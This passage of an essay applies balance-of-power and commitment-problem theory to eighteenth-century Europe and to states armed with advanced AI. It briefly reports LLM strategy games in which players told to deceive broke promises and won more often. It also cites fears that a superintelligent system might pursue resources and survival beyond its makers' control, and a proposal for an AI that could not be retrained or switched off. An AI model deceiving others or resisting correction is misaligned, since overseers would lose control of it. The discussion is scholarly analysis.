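The simple models do not address why states fight costly wars. If both sides know roughly how a war would end, they could agree on that result at the start and save the expense. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell describes two broad reasons they may not. They may lack information, since each side knows things about its own strength or determination that the other does not. A state may also be unable to commit to keeping a bargain once its situation has changed.

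The second problem can cause war even when nobody is misinformed. Suppose two states have revenue of 100 a year to divide for two years, and fighting would destroy a tenth of the remaining revenue. The stronger state has an 80 per cent chance of winning now, so it can expect 144 from a war. By next year its chance will have fallen to 30 per cent, and it could expect only 27 from fighting. Its rival could hand over the entire 100 this year but would have no reason to give it more than 27 next year. The stronger state therefore attacks now, because 127 is less than 144.

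Both states would have done better with a peaceful division of 150 to 50. The weaker one expects only 36 from the war, so it would gladly promise 50 of next year's revenue to avoid it. But as Powell (2006) explains in *War as a Commitment Problem*, the weaker state will want to break that promise once it is stronger, and its adversary knows this. The size of the shift in power matters, because if the stronger state's chance of winning were going to fall only to 50 per cent, it could count on 145 without fighting and would have no reason to attack.

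Frederick's return to the war in 1744 fits this reasoning. Austria was doing well against France and Bavaria, and if it won, he could not rely on its promise to leave him Silesia. His invasion of Saxony in 1756 is similar. He may also have wanted more land in both cases, but he would have had a reason to attack even if he had wanted only to keep what he held.

Powell (2006) also applies the mechanism to surprise attacks and to disputes over things that affect future strength, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967. Silesia was one such case, because its taxes and recruits strengthened whoever held it. In the example of X and Y, the 50 units that X gives up also become part of Y's army. Y stops only because further gains are arithmetically impossible. A real government that gave up a fortress to keep the peace might have to make another concession the next year, to a neighbour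 that was now harder to resist.

Fearon worked out when a stronger state's demands for territory end. If small transfers change the odds of victory only gradually, the weaker state gives up land piece by piece and there is no war. It loses nearly everything over time if a little land greatly improves the new owner's odds. If the land makes less difference, the concessions lead to a stable division, which Fearon describes as a rough balance of power. War can break out when a single transfer would make the odds jump.

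Frederick's plan to take Poland piece by piece was the first kind of process. Austria after 1748 was closer to the second, because it had lost a rich province but could still defend the rest. This result is a problem for both sides of the historical debate, because it means the same customs and ambitions could produce either a partition or a lasting balance, depending on geography and fortifications.

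Some political scientists doubt that Powell's mechanism explains many wars. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, observe that large and rapid shifts in economic strength are exceedingly rare. This is a good objection where power depends on economic growth, but it matters less for the eighteenth century, when a government could lose most of its security in a few months because an ally deserted or two rivals made an alliance. Between 1748 and 1756, for example, Austria had to win over France and Russia rather than outgrow Prussia.

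### Vienna as a self-enforcing settlement

Theorists had long argued about whether war was less likely when strength was evenly distributed or when one side was clearly stronger. Powell (1996) found that neither was safer in itself. In the model, the risk of war depended on whether states already had roughly what they could expect to win by force. A strong state that holds little has a reason to fight, and so does any state whose strength has recently grown well beyond what it holds.

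In *Territory and Commitment*, Slantchev (2005) argues that the great powers stayed at peace after 1815 because their settlement enforced itself. The argument uses concepts from game theory but is made in words rather than equations. A settlement enforces itself when each government, acting only for its own benefit, does better by keeping it than by breaking it. Some states keep it because they are satisfied with what they get from it. Dissatisfied states keep it because they expect that an attempt to change it would fail. To deter them, the states threatening to resist must have their own interest in doing so and enough strength to inflict serious harm on a state that makes the attempt.

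In Slantchev's account, the Vienna settlement met these conditions because of how the powers bargained over it. Britain and Russia, the two strongest, were satisfied with what they got. France and Prussia were the most likely to want changes, but the peacemakers drew the borders so that any move by either would hurt several others able to resist it. The peacemakers also had an unusual opportunity to redraw the borders because most of the small states of central Europe were already gone.

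The guarantees that Charles VI collected for his daughter's inheritance had none of these strengths. Slantchev regards the short-lived alliances of the eighteenth century as a demonstration of the commitment problem. He argues that states wanted the same things before and after 1815, but could expect different consequences if they pursued them.

If that is right, selfish states in anarchy do not automatically prey on each other, and they can stop doing so without adopting new moral standards. Schroeder would then be right that the two orders worked differently but wrong about the main cause. Slantchev thinks the evidence for a change in norms is thin and depends too much on interpreting phrases. As an example of self-interest, he points out that Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, joined Metternich in protecting France from Russian influence and Prussian demands in 1815 only when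 an agreement between France and Russia looked likely.

The theory could become circular, since one might call Russia satisfied because it kept the peace. Slantchev tries to avoid this by judging satisfaction from what each power obtained at Vienna and by saying what would count against the argument: an attempt by Britain or Russia to overturn the territorial settlement, or an unopposed change to it by France or Prussia. He expected France and Prussia to make small probes and retreat when others objected. He also expected Russia to abandon Catherine II's practice of playing Austria and Prussia off against each other. Belgian independence was compatible with the theory because Belgium became neutral and did not join France.

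Alexander I's restraint in the winter of 1814–15 is as hard for Slantchev to explain as it is for Schroeder, because there was not yet a settlement to enforce. Either Alexander valued peace for other reasons, or he thought war was riskier than Rendall does.

Slantchev also explains why the settlement did not last. It fixed the distribution of territory, but the value of that territory could still change. Prussia received land in the Rhineland that few people valued in 1815 but that later became the basis of its industrial strength. The settlement also left out the Ottoman Empire, where Britain and Russia had conflicting interests. During the Crimean War, France was able to turn Russia, which had helped to uphold the settlement, against it. Powell's model would predict trouble in both cases, because states' strength no longer matched their shares.

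### Rival players run by language models

Researchers have also had AI language models play competing states or commanders. These experiments allow researchers to change one condition at a time, but they show how particular AI systems behave under particular rules and are not evidence of what Frederick or Kaunitz would have done.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran 320 games with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. In each round, every player chose to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The instructions ranked the outcomes from best to worst: attacking a passive opponent, peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while under attack.

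| Condition | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who could send messages | 42.5% |
| Two players who knew there were ten rounds | 100% |

War was more common with three players, partly because there was one more player who might attack. If each model had attacked as often as it did in the two-player games, and every player had chosen independently, about 71 per cent of the three-player games would have ended in war. Most of the remaining increase came from Sonnet, which never attacked in the ordinary two-player games. With three players, 30 per cent of its games ended in war.

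The experiment provides little evidence about balancing, because the players had no resources to divide and could not join the weaker side. Its results on messages are more useful. The players' promises were not binding, but they reduced the number of wars by about a third. One GPT-5 player proposed that anyone who meant to attack should announce it a round in advance. The universal war in games with a known end is less relevant to the eighteenth century, because no ruler knew when the contest would end.

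O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, built a game with more room for diplomacy, based on the board game Risk. Four players compete for 12 territories, and each has a secret pair of regions to conquer. They can see only the territory they hold or border. They can negotiate in private, lie, and send troops to strengthen an opponent, but no rule makes them keep a bargain. The researchers ran more than 1,100 games with AI models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, including 82 with one human player.

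The AI players kept about 70 per cent of their agreements and the humans about 65 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. An ordinary AI player won 22.2 per cent of its games. When O'Neill and colleagues barred a player from negotiating, it won 12.3 per cent. Players told to deal with a single partner won 16.7 per cent. That drop could also be due to chance, but it is consistent with Gulick's view that governments should stay free to change allies. Players told to deceive others when necessary kept fewer of their promises and won 32.7 per cent.

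Bad faith helps players in this game partly because it ends with a single winner. Every alliance has to break down eventually, and a player who wins by betraying an ally never has to deal with that ally again. Eighteenth-century rulers usually had to keep dealing with the allies they betrayed. Frederick twice made a separate peace in the 1740s and left France to fight on without him, and in 1756 France allied with Austria.

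## What each reading implies for a balance among AI-armed states

In these games, AI models stood in for states. Most writers on AI and world politics focus instead on real governments that may soon control much more capable systems. Some writers hope for a balance in which several such states restrain one another and none dominates. Others expect one state or one AI system to end up in control, or fear that the rivalry will cause a war first.

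Their arguments mostly concern superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If AI systems can do AI research, each generation could speed up work on the next, and a small lead might become a decisive one. A balance among AI-armed states is possible only if this doesn't happen or rivals can stop it.

### Hopes for an AI-era balance, and doubts

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose deterrence by sabotage. They argue that no superpower would accept a large disadvantage in AI, so any state that bid for dominance would face sabotage, from covert interference with model training to physical attacks on data centres, and that governments, knowing this, would not try. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and hope that it would eventually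 lead to détente and a negotiated sharing of AI's benefits.

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, doubts that the threat is credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he points out that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither government would have an obvious threshold for when to strike, and each would watch the other with something close to paranoia. He also thinks that MAIM rests on a misreading of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM requires each side to be ready to strike first.

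*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, defends MAIM by arguing that the danger comes from building superintelligence, not from the doctrine. It argues that governments that fear a rival's insurmountable lead will consider sabotage anyway, so it is better to have stabilising measures in place. This is a fair reply to the charge that MAIM creates the tension, but it doesn't show that threats of sabotage would work.

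Matthew Rendall, who has also studied Russia's restraint in 1814–15, is among those who want to avoid an AI race altogether. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a state that races may lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI it builds. They criticise Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely for a lead and then use it to set up an international safety regime. His plan for primacy assumes, as they point out, that China would not attack first and that Washington would use its lead for safety.

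In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks several powerful AI systems are more likely than a single dominant one. Much of the reasoning also applies to states. A leading system would have to turn its advantage into dominance before its rivals caught up. Millidge doubts it could, because training a successor takes three to six months, returns on extra resources seem to diminish, and political influence takes years to build. A cyberattack on rival laboratories would be quicker, but the defenders would have capable AI too.

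If no system pulls far ahead early, the weaker ones can combine against the strongest. Millidge compares this to multiplayer strategy games such as Civilization, where players gang up on the leader. This balance keeps several players alive, but they usually end up in two nearly equal blocs that fight each other indefinitely.

Other writers argue that several powers would be better than one, whether or not that outcome is likely. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that a single controlling institution would stagnate, attract ruthless people and create a single point of failure. *The Polarity Problem* suggests that humanity might survive among many superintelligent systems even if most of them did not share its interests, because weak actors can gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states often do. Poland tried this in 1790 by allying with Prussia, which took part of its territory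 three years later.

### How these writers use history

Few of these proposals rest on the eighteenth century. Mazarr draws mainly on the Cold War, as do Hendrycks and colleagues. Rendall and colleagues mention Thucydides on shifting power but take their closest precedents from the nuclear age. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, uses current figures for models, chips and spending.

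Millidge suggests in a footnote that earlier empires stopped growing mainly because they could not hold themselves together. On this account, European states of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries could run huge empires with few revolts, and hostile coalitions became the main limit on their growth. This fits the wars against Louis XIV and Napoleon better than the years between them. From 1713 to 1792 nobody tried to conquer the continent, and lack of money stopped some wars at least as much as coalitions did. Internal trouble had not disappeared either, since Britain lost thirteen American colonies to a revolt that France joined.

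Participants in a 2026 exchange on an online forum used European history to argue about whether systems with several powers last. One side cited a remark that such systems have proved durable among the states that followed the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, and among plankton. The other side answered that the Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 sovereign states in 1648, while about seven occupy the same territory today, nearly all of them in the European Union and NATO. They saw this as a long-run trend towards a single power.

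Both facts are broadly right, but they concern different kinds of state. Europe still had several great powers long after most of the small German states had disappeared. Most of those small states outlived the eighteenth-century balance and disappeared in the reorganisation of 1803–06 or during German unification. Their fate shows the danger to weak states, but it is much weaker evidence about whether one strong state will absorb the rest, because unified Germany became one great power among several and failed twice to dominate the others.

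The word "Westphalian" can also mislead, because it suggests one kind of international politics from 1648 to the present. Teschke (2012), in *La théorisation du système étatique westphalien*, rejects the common view that the peace of 1648 codified modern international relations and traces the politics of the following century and a half to the property relations of the time. If he is right, states may have survived before 1800 for different reasons than they have since.

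Forum participants also discussed the philosopher Bertrand Russell's prediction, made around 1950, that unless something unforeseen happened, the century would end in catastrophe or in a single world government. One participant thought Russell had been wrong because weapons changed less than he expected, and nobody learned to intercept nuclear missiles reliably. Another gave more credit to agreement, citing the superpowers' 1972 treaty to limit missile defences. If the Cold War balance lasted because technology slowed down, very fast progress could end a balance among AI-armed states.

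### Two leading powers instead of five

Europe had five great powers in 1763, whereas Segal describes the world of AI as bipolar, meaning that two states lead it. In 2024 the United States produced forty notable AI models, China fifteen and Europe three. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China had 15 per cent.

If strength were equal to computing power, there would be no balance to preserve, because the United States would hold three-quarters of the total and all other countries combined would hold a quarter. In the simple models of Wagner and of Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, nobody can stop a state with more than half of the total strength. Millidge's argument about coalitions would not hold in this case either, because it assumes a leader that can beat any one rival but not several together.

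Computing power is a poor measure of national strength. China has nuclear weapons and trains nearly half of the world's best AI researchers, though many of them go to the United States. But the computing figures do show how little help third parties could give. Kaunitz could replace Britain with France as Austria's ally, and Frederick could turn to Russia after he lost France. If the United States pulled ahead in AI, China would have no third power of similar strength to turn to.

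Waltz thought a balance between two powers was safer than one among several, because each knows whom to watch and cannot leave resistance to somebody else. France and Britain left it to others over Poland in 1772.

Governments today also share control of their strength with companies. Segal reports that American private investment in AI exceeded 109 billion dollars in 2024, while the federal government put about 3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Companies understand the technology better than their regulators, and could cut weaker states off from it in a dispute. The Communist Party has firmer control in China. A balance between the United States and China could therefore depend partly on decisions by American firms that have no responsibility for maintaining it.

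Control over the AI itself is less certain still. Frederick's soldiers sometimes deserted, but they did not pursue their own foreign policy. Rendall and colleagues fear that a superintelligent system might, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and a better chance of survival. This risk has no eighteenth-century equivalent, and states could lose control of their AI systems even if they balanced one another perfectly.

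### Measuring strength, and how fast it shifts

An eighteenth-century minister could estimate a neighbour's regiments, revenue and population, though he often misjudged its allies. AI is harder to count than ships or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues note, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise. One side could also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had broken into its computer systems. Both sides might then expect to win, which Powell identifies as a cause of war.

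This is a particular problem for deterrence by sabotage. As AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues, MAIM requires governments to see how close their rivals are to superintelligence, which is harder to do reliably than its proponents admit. Data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, so outsiders can find many of them. A better training method would be much harder to notice, and it could make a state stronger without any new buildings.

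Justi objected to the old balance because he thought a state's strength depends on how well its rulers govern it. Segal notes that some weaker AI powers hope using the technology widely will matter as much as inventing it. If they are right, counting chips or leading models could be as misleading a measure of a state's strength as Justi thought counting provinces was.

The speed of change matters even more. Millidge argues that a leader can break away only if AI doubles its capability in much less time than rivals need to catch up. For a lead of six months, and assuming that both sides improve at the same steady rate, the leader's advantage would be:

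| Time for capability to double | Leader's capability compared with its rival's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

Nobody knows how to measure a doubling of general capability, so the table only illustrates the mechanism. A six-month lead is an ordinary inequality of the kind Prussia lived with for decades if growth is slow, but it would be overwhelming if growth is very fast. If returns diminish as AI improves, the rival would gradually catch up.

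Mazarr thinks superintelligence will come in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment will give one side absolute superiority. Rendall and colleagues take the possibility of rapid progress more seriously, and suggest it may already be in its early stage because AI coding agents now help build AI. They cite an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade.

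A rapid shift in power would create a severe version of Powell's commitment problem, because a rival could not count on the leading state's promise not to abuse its new strength. Monteiro and Debs object that economic strength rarely shifts so fast, but their objection would not apply to AI that rapidly improved itself.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why preventive war may still not follow. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They may also be unable to destroy a rival's programme, and would have to attack a nuclear power for doing something that looked harmless. But Rendall and colleagues add that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. An early attack was more likely to succeed in the eighteenth century. Frederick occupied Saxony within weeks in 1756, but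 a general today could not be confident of such quick success against hundreds of guarded data centres.

### What could serve as compensation

Compensation requires something that governments can divide. Chips are the closest equivalent to eighteenth-century provinces, since a government can count, sell or withhold them. Hendrycks and colleagues liken them to a currency of power. The United States has repeatedly relaxed its limits on chip exports and has allowed Nvidia's H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions, as Rendall and colleagues report. One can easily imagine Washington supplying chips in return for Chinese restraint elsewhere.

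But chips differ from provinces. Prussia collected taxes from Silesia every year after taking it, while a chip is out of date within several years and its seller can refuse to supply the next one. The seller therefore keeps some influence over the buyer. Governments can also have more chips and power stations built, and they can share a copy of an AI model without losing their own. In the invented example, D lost territory because A, B and C could grow only by taking part of a fixed total. If A could compensate B and C with goods it produced itself, D would have much less to fear.

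This does favour an AI-era balance, but only to a limited extent. A government that cares about being stronger than its rival loses by sharing, however much it keeps. Chips also strengthen the state that receives them, as Silesia strengthened Prussia, and could make that state's next demand harder to refuse.

Markets and influence are harder to expand for both sides at once. A country that runs its banks, hospitals and army on American AI has less use for Chinese AI. The two leading powers might agree on which countries each would supply, and those countries might have little say. Such a deal would be more like the treaties of 1720 to 1772, in which Poland's neighbours promised one another to keep it weak, than like the partition that followed.

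Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could help governments monitor agreements and bind themselves to keep them. This would be good for the parties to an agreement, but third states would have reason to worry, because in Wagner's model the attackers' distrust of each other saves their victim.

### Who would stand where Poland stood

Taiwan is one candidate. It makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to raise the risk that a crisis there turns into war. But Taiwan does not closely resemble Poland. Only one of the two leading powers claims Taiwan, so they are unlikely to divide it. Poland's peasants also went on paying taxes after 1772, whereas chip factories need specialist staff and foreign equipment, so an invader might capture factories that could no longer produce much. That risk reduces the gain from conquest, but a government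 that was falling behind might still prefer that nobody had the chips.

Middle powers such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and the members of the European Union are closer to Poland's position before the partition. They have money and skills but lag far behind in AI. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, expects that superintelligence will probably come from American companies, and suggests that the United States could end up producing as much as 99 per cent of the world's output. In such a world, middle powers could keep their borders and governments and still depend on Washington for most of what mattered, much as Poland's kings depended on St Petersburg.

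Many of these countries hope to gain an advantage in one part of the supply chain, such as chips, energy or data centres, but Segal doubts this will be enough. If the best models continue to need enormous amounts of money and power, and can help improve themselves, the middle powers may never catch up.

The plan that Forethought published for them does not ask them to. It recommends that they use the leverage they have now to secure access to American AI on equal terms, by:

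- building secure data centres for American AI companies
- using AI widely, so that cutting them off would cost those companies a lot of money
- buying large stakes in the companies
- supporting the United States abroad
- being willing to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead

The last of these is the most important and the most dangerous. In the models of the 1980s, a weak state survives if stronger states need it to win. A country that makes essential equipment could be needed in the same way, even if it has few AI chips of its own. But its threat to side with China works only if China would be a more dependable partner than Prussia was for Poland.

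Forethought also suggests that middle powers should eventually demand kill switches on American data centres, which they could use if the United States broke its word. When powers broke their promises to Charles VI, they kept what he had given them, but a kill switch would let the weaker party take something back. That makes it hard to see why the United States would agree to one unless it badly needed allied chips.

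As a last resort, middle powers would ask for superintelligence that refuses to help crush them. The United States might give up little by agreeing if it had no wish to conquer its allies. But Forethought admits that the promise would bind only if Americans could never retrain, replace or switch off the AI, which would mean giving it permanent military and political power. Foreign inspectors would have to establish who would win a conflict between the AI and its makers, which they could not do by examining the software alone.

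It is also uncertain whether strong middle powers would make the world better off. A Forethought author, who lives in Britain and admits to some bias, thinks they would protect against the failure of a single dominant government and preserve more democracies, but also lists a higher risk of war, more pressure to race and greater difficulty in controlling biological weapons. These risks are close to the revisionist case against the eighteenth-century balance of power.

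### Whether nuclear weapons rule out dismemberment

Coalitions tried to break up Austria in 1741 and Prussia in 1756. Nobody could do this now to a country whose nuclear weapons would survive a first strike, because the attackers would lose their own cities. The United States, China and Russia are therefore much safer from dismemberment than any great power was before 1792, whatever their rivals want.

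AI might weaken this protection. Some analysts worry that it could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence reliable. Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat even methods designed by a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues report both views and point out that even mistaken fears of a first strike might make states quick to fire in a crisis. They also cite arguments that AI could make nuclear forces harder to destroy.

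Forethought advises middle powers to keep any nuclear forces they already have that can retaliate, but this does not help most countries, including Japan and South Korea, because they have no nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence also protects territory better than independence. A government might launch its missiles to stop an invasion, but it would hardly do so because a foreign company had raised the price of AI or restricted access to it. States with nuclear weapons can therefore survive and still become dependent on foreign AI.

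### What follows from the traditional account

The traditional account gives reason to hope that the leading states will stay independent, but it doesn't imply peace between them. In Gulick's theory, states must sometimes fight a rival before it grows too strong. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) follows the same logic, with sabotage instead of preventive war.

Vattel's rule for acting early weighed the size of a danger as well as its probability. Under that rule, even a small chance that a rival's superintelligence would mean permanent subjection would seem to justify an attack, and each government would estimate that chance for itself. A nuclear war could kill more people within hours than died in battle in all the wars that Schroeder counted between 1715 and 1792.

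AI also casts doubt on two of Gulick's assumptions: that governments can estimate one another's strength and that no state is already too strong to resist. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that even if sabotage deterred everyone at first, the effect would be temporary, because hardware and methods will keep improving. The traditional account therefore gives more support to a balance in the next few years than to one that must survive the arrival of superintelligence.

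### What follows from Schroeder's reading

Schroeder's reading gives little reason to trust rivalry without agreed limits, since the custom of compensation drew even reluctant governments into predation. But if customs caused much of that predation, governments can agree on better ones.

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM comes closest to this. He wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects, to be more open about their intentions, and to cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists with biological weapons. Each would also disperse and protect its own systems so that it had less to fear from a surprise attack. He concedes there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem. He also wants the United States to keep investing to avoid falling behind, and a Chinese planner could easily mistake that for racing.

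The order of 1815 had advantages that these proposals lack. Everyone could see whether an army had crossed a border. Inspectors would need far more access to check an agreement on AI, and Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. The two strongest powers in 1815 were also satisfied with the settlement, which came after a generation of war. If Jervis is right that concerts form only after such wars, the United States and China would have to form one in peacetime, which no earlier powers have done.

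Schroeder's work on intermediary states suggests an option missing from the plan for middle powers, in which Washington and Beijing would both promise to leave certain countries free to buy AI from either. This would be a modern equivalent of the joint guarantees for Switzerland and Belgium. Middle powers could accept it without threatening to change sides, but it would last only while both leading powers preferred it to a larger share for themselves.

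### What follows from Sofka's reading

Sofka argues that rulers held back mainly because they lacked the means to do more. The same may be true of a government that seems content with its position today. AI could make officials, weapons and perhaps soldiers much cheaper, and the government's neighbours might not discover that it wanted more until its resources had grown.

Some American politicians also talk about AI much as the mercantilists talked about trade, as if one country's gain must be another's loss. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that China does not yet appear to be racing for superintelligence. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people linked to the United States have built up almost all of the story that China is racing for dominance.

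If he is right, much of the present rivalry rests on a belief governments could give up. But it is not clear that today's politicians are wrong about superintelligence, as the mercantilists were about trade. Economic growth from AI could leave more for everyone, but only one side could hold a decisive military lead. On Sofka's reading, the danger is greatest if AI gives governments new means while they still believe that only one of them can be safe.

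### What follows from Teschke's reading

No leading state today lives off land and treats it as family property, as continental rulers did in Teschke's account. The United States and China get most of their income from industry, services and trade, and neither could become much richer by annexing land with a few million farmers. Much of the evidence from Silesia and Poland is therefore a weak guide to the future.

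His exception for Britain is more relevant. Modern states resemble eighteenth-century Britain more than Prussia, which is mildly encouraging. But although Britain left European land alone, it fought France across the world for colonies and trade. China and the United States could likewise respect each other's borders while competing for chips, energy and customers. His theory would become more worrying if rulers could not buy or manufacture some essential input to AI and had to control a particular place to get it.

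### One system is not enough

All these implications come from one group of states over about eighty years. Those states shared a religious heritage, related royal families and many diplomatic practices, any of which could have affected the outcome. A historian cannot tell from one system which features made it stable or predatory, and Schroeder, Sofka and Teschke each fit a different explanation to the same events.

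*The Balance of Power in World History*, a collection edited by Stuart Kaufman, Richard Little and William Wohlforth, widens the comparison beyond modern Europe. Ancient China is an obvious case to include, and a theorist who knew only that case would expect a balance of power to end in empire. Several kingdoms competed for more than two centuries and repeatedly formed coalitions against Qin, the strongest of them. Qin broke up the coalitions and had conquered all its rivals by 221 BC.

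More cases would help show how rival states tend to behave, but some participants in the forum debates object to reasoning from historical cases at all. They argue that past systems lasted until something disrupted them, often suddenly, and that history offers no example of states whose technology could improve itself. This is a strong objection to using the eighteenth century to forecast a world with superintelligence. It is weaker for the years before then, when human governments will still have to decide whether to trust a treaty, arm against a rival or betray a neighbour.
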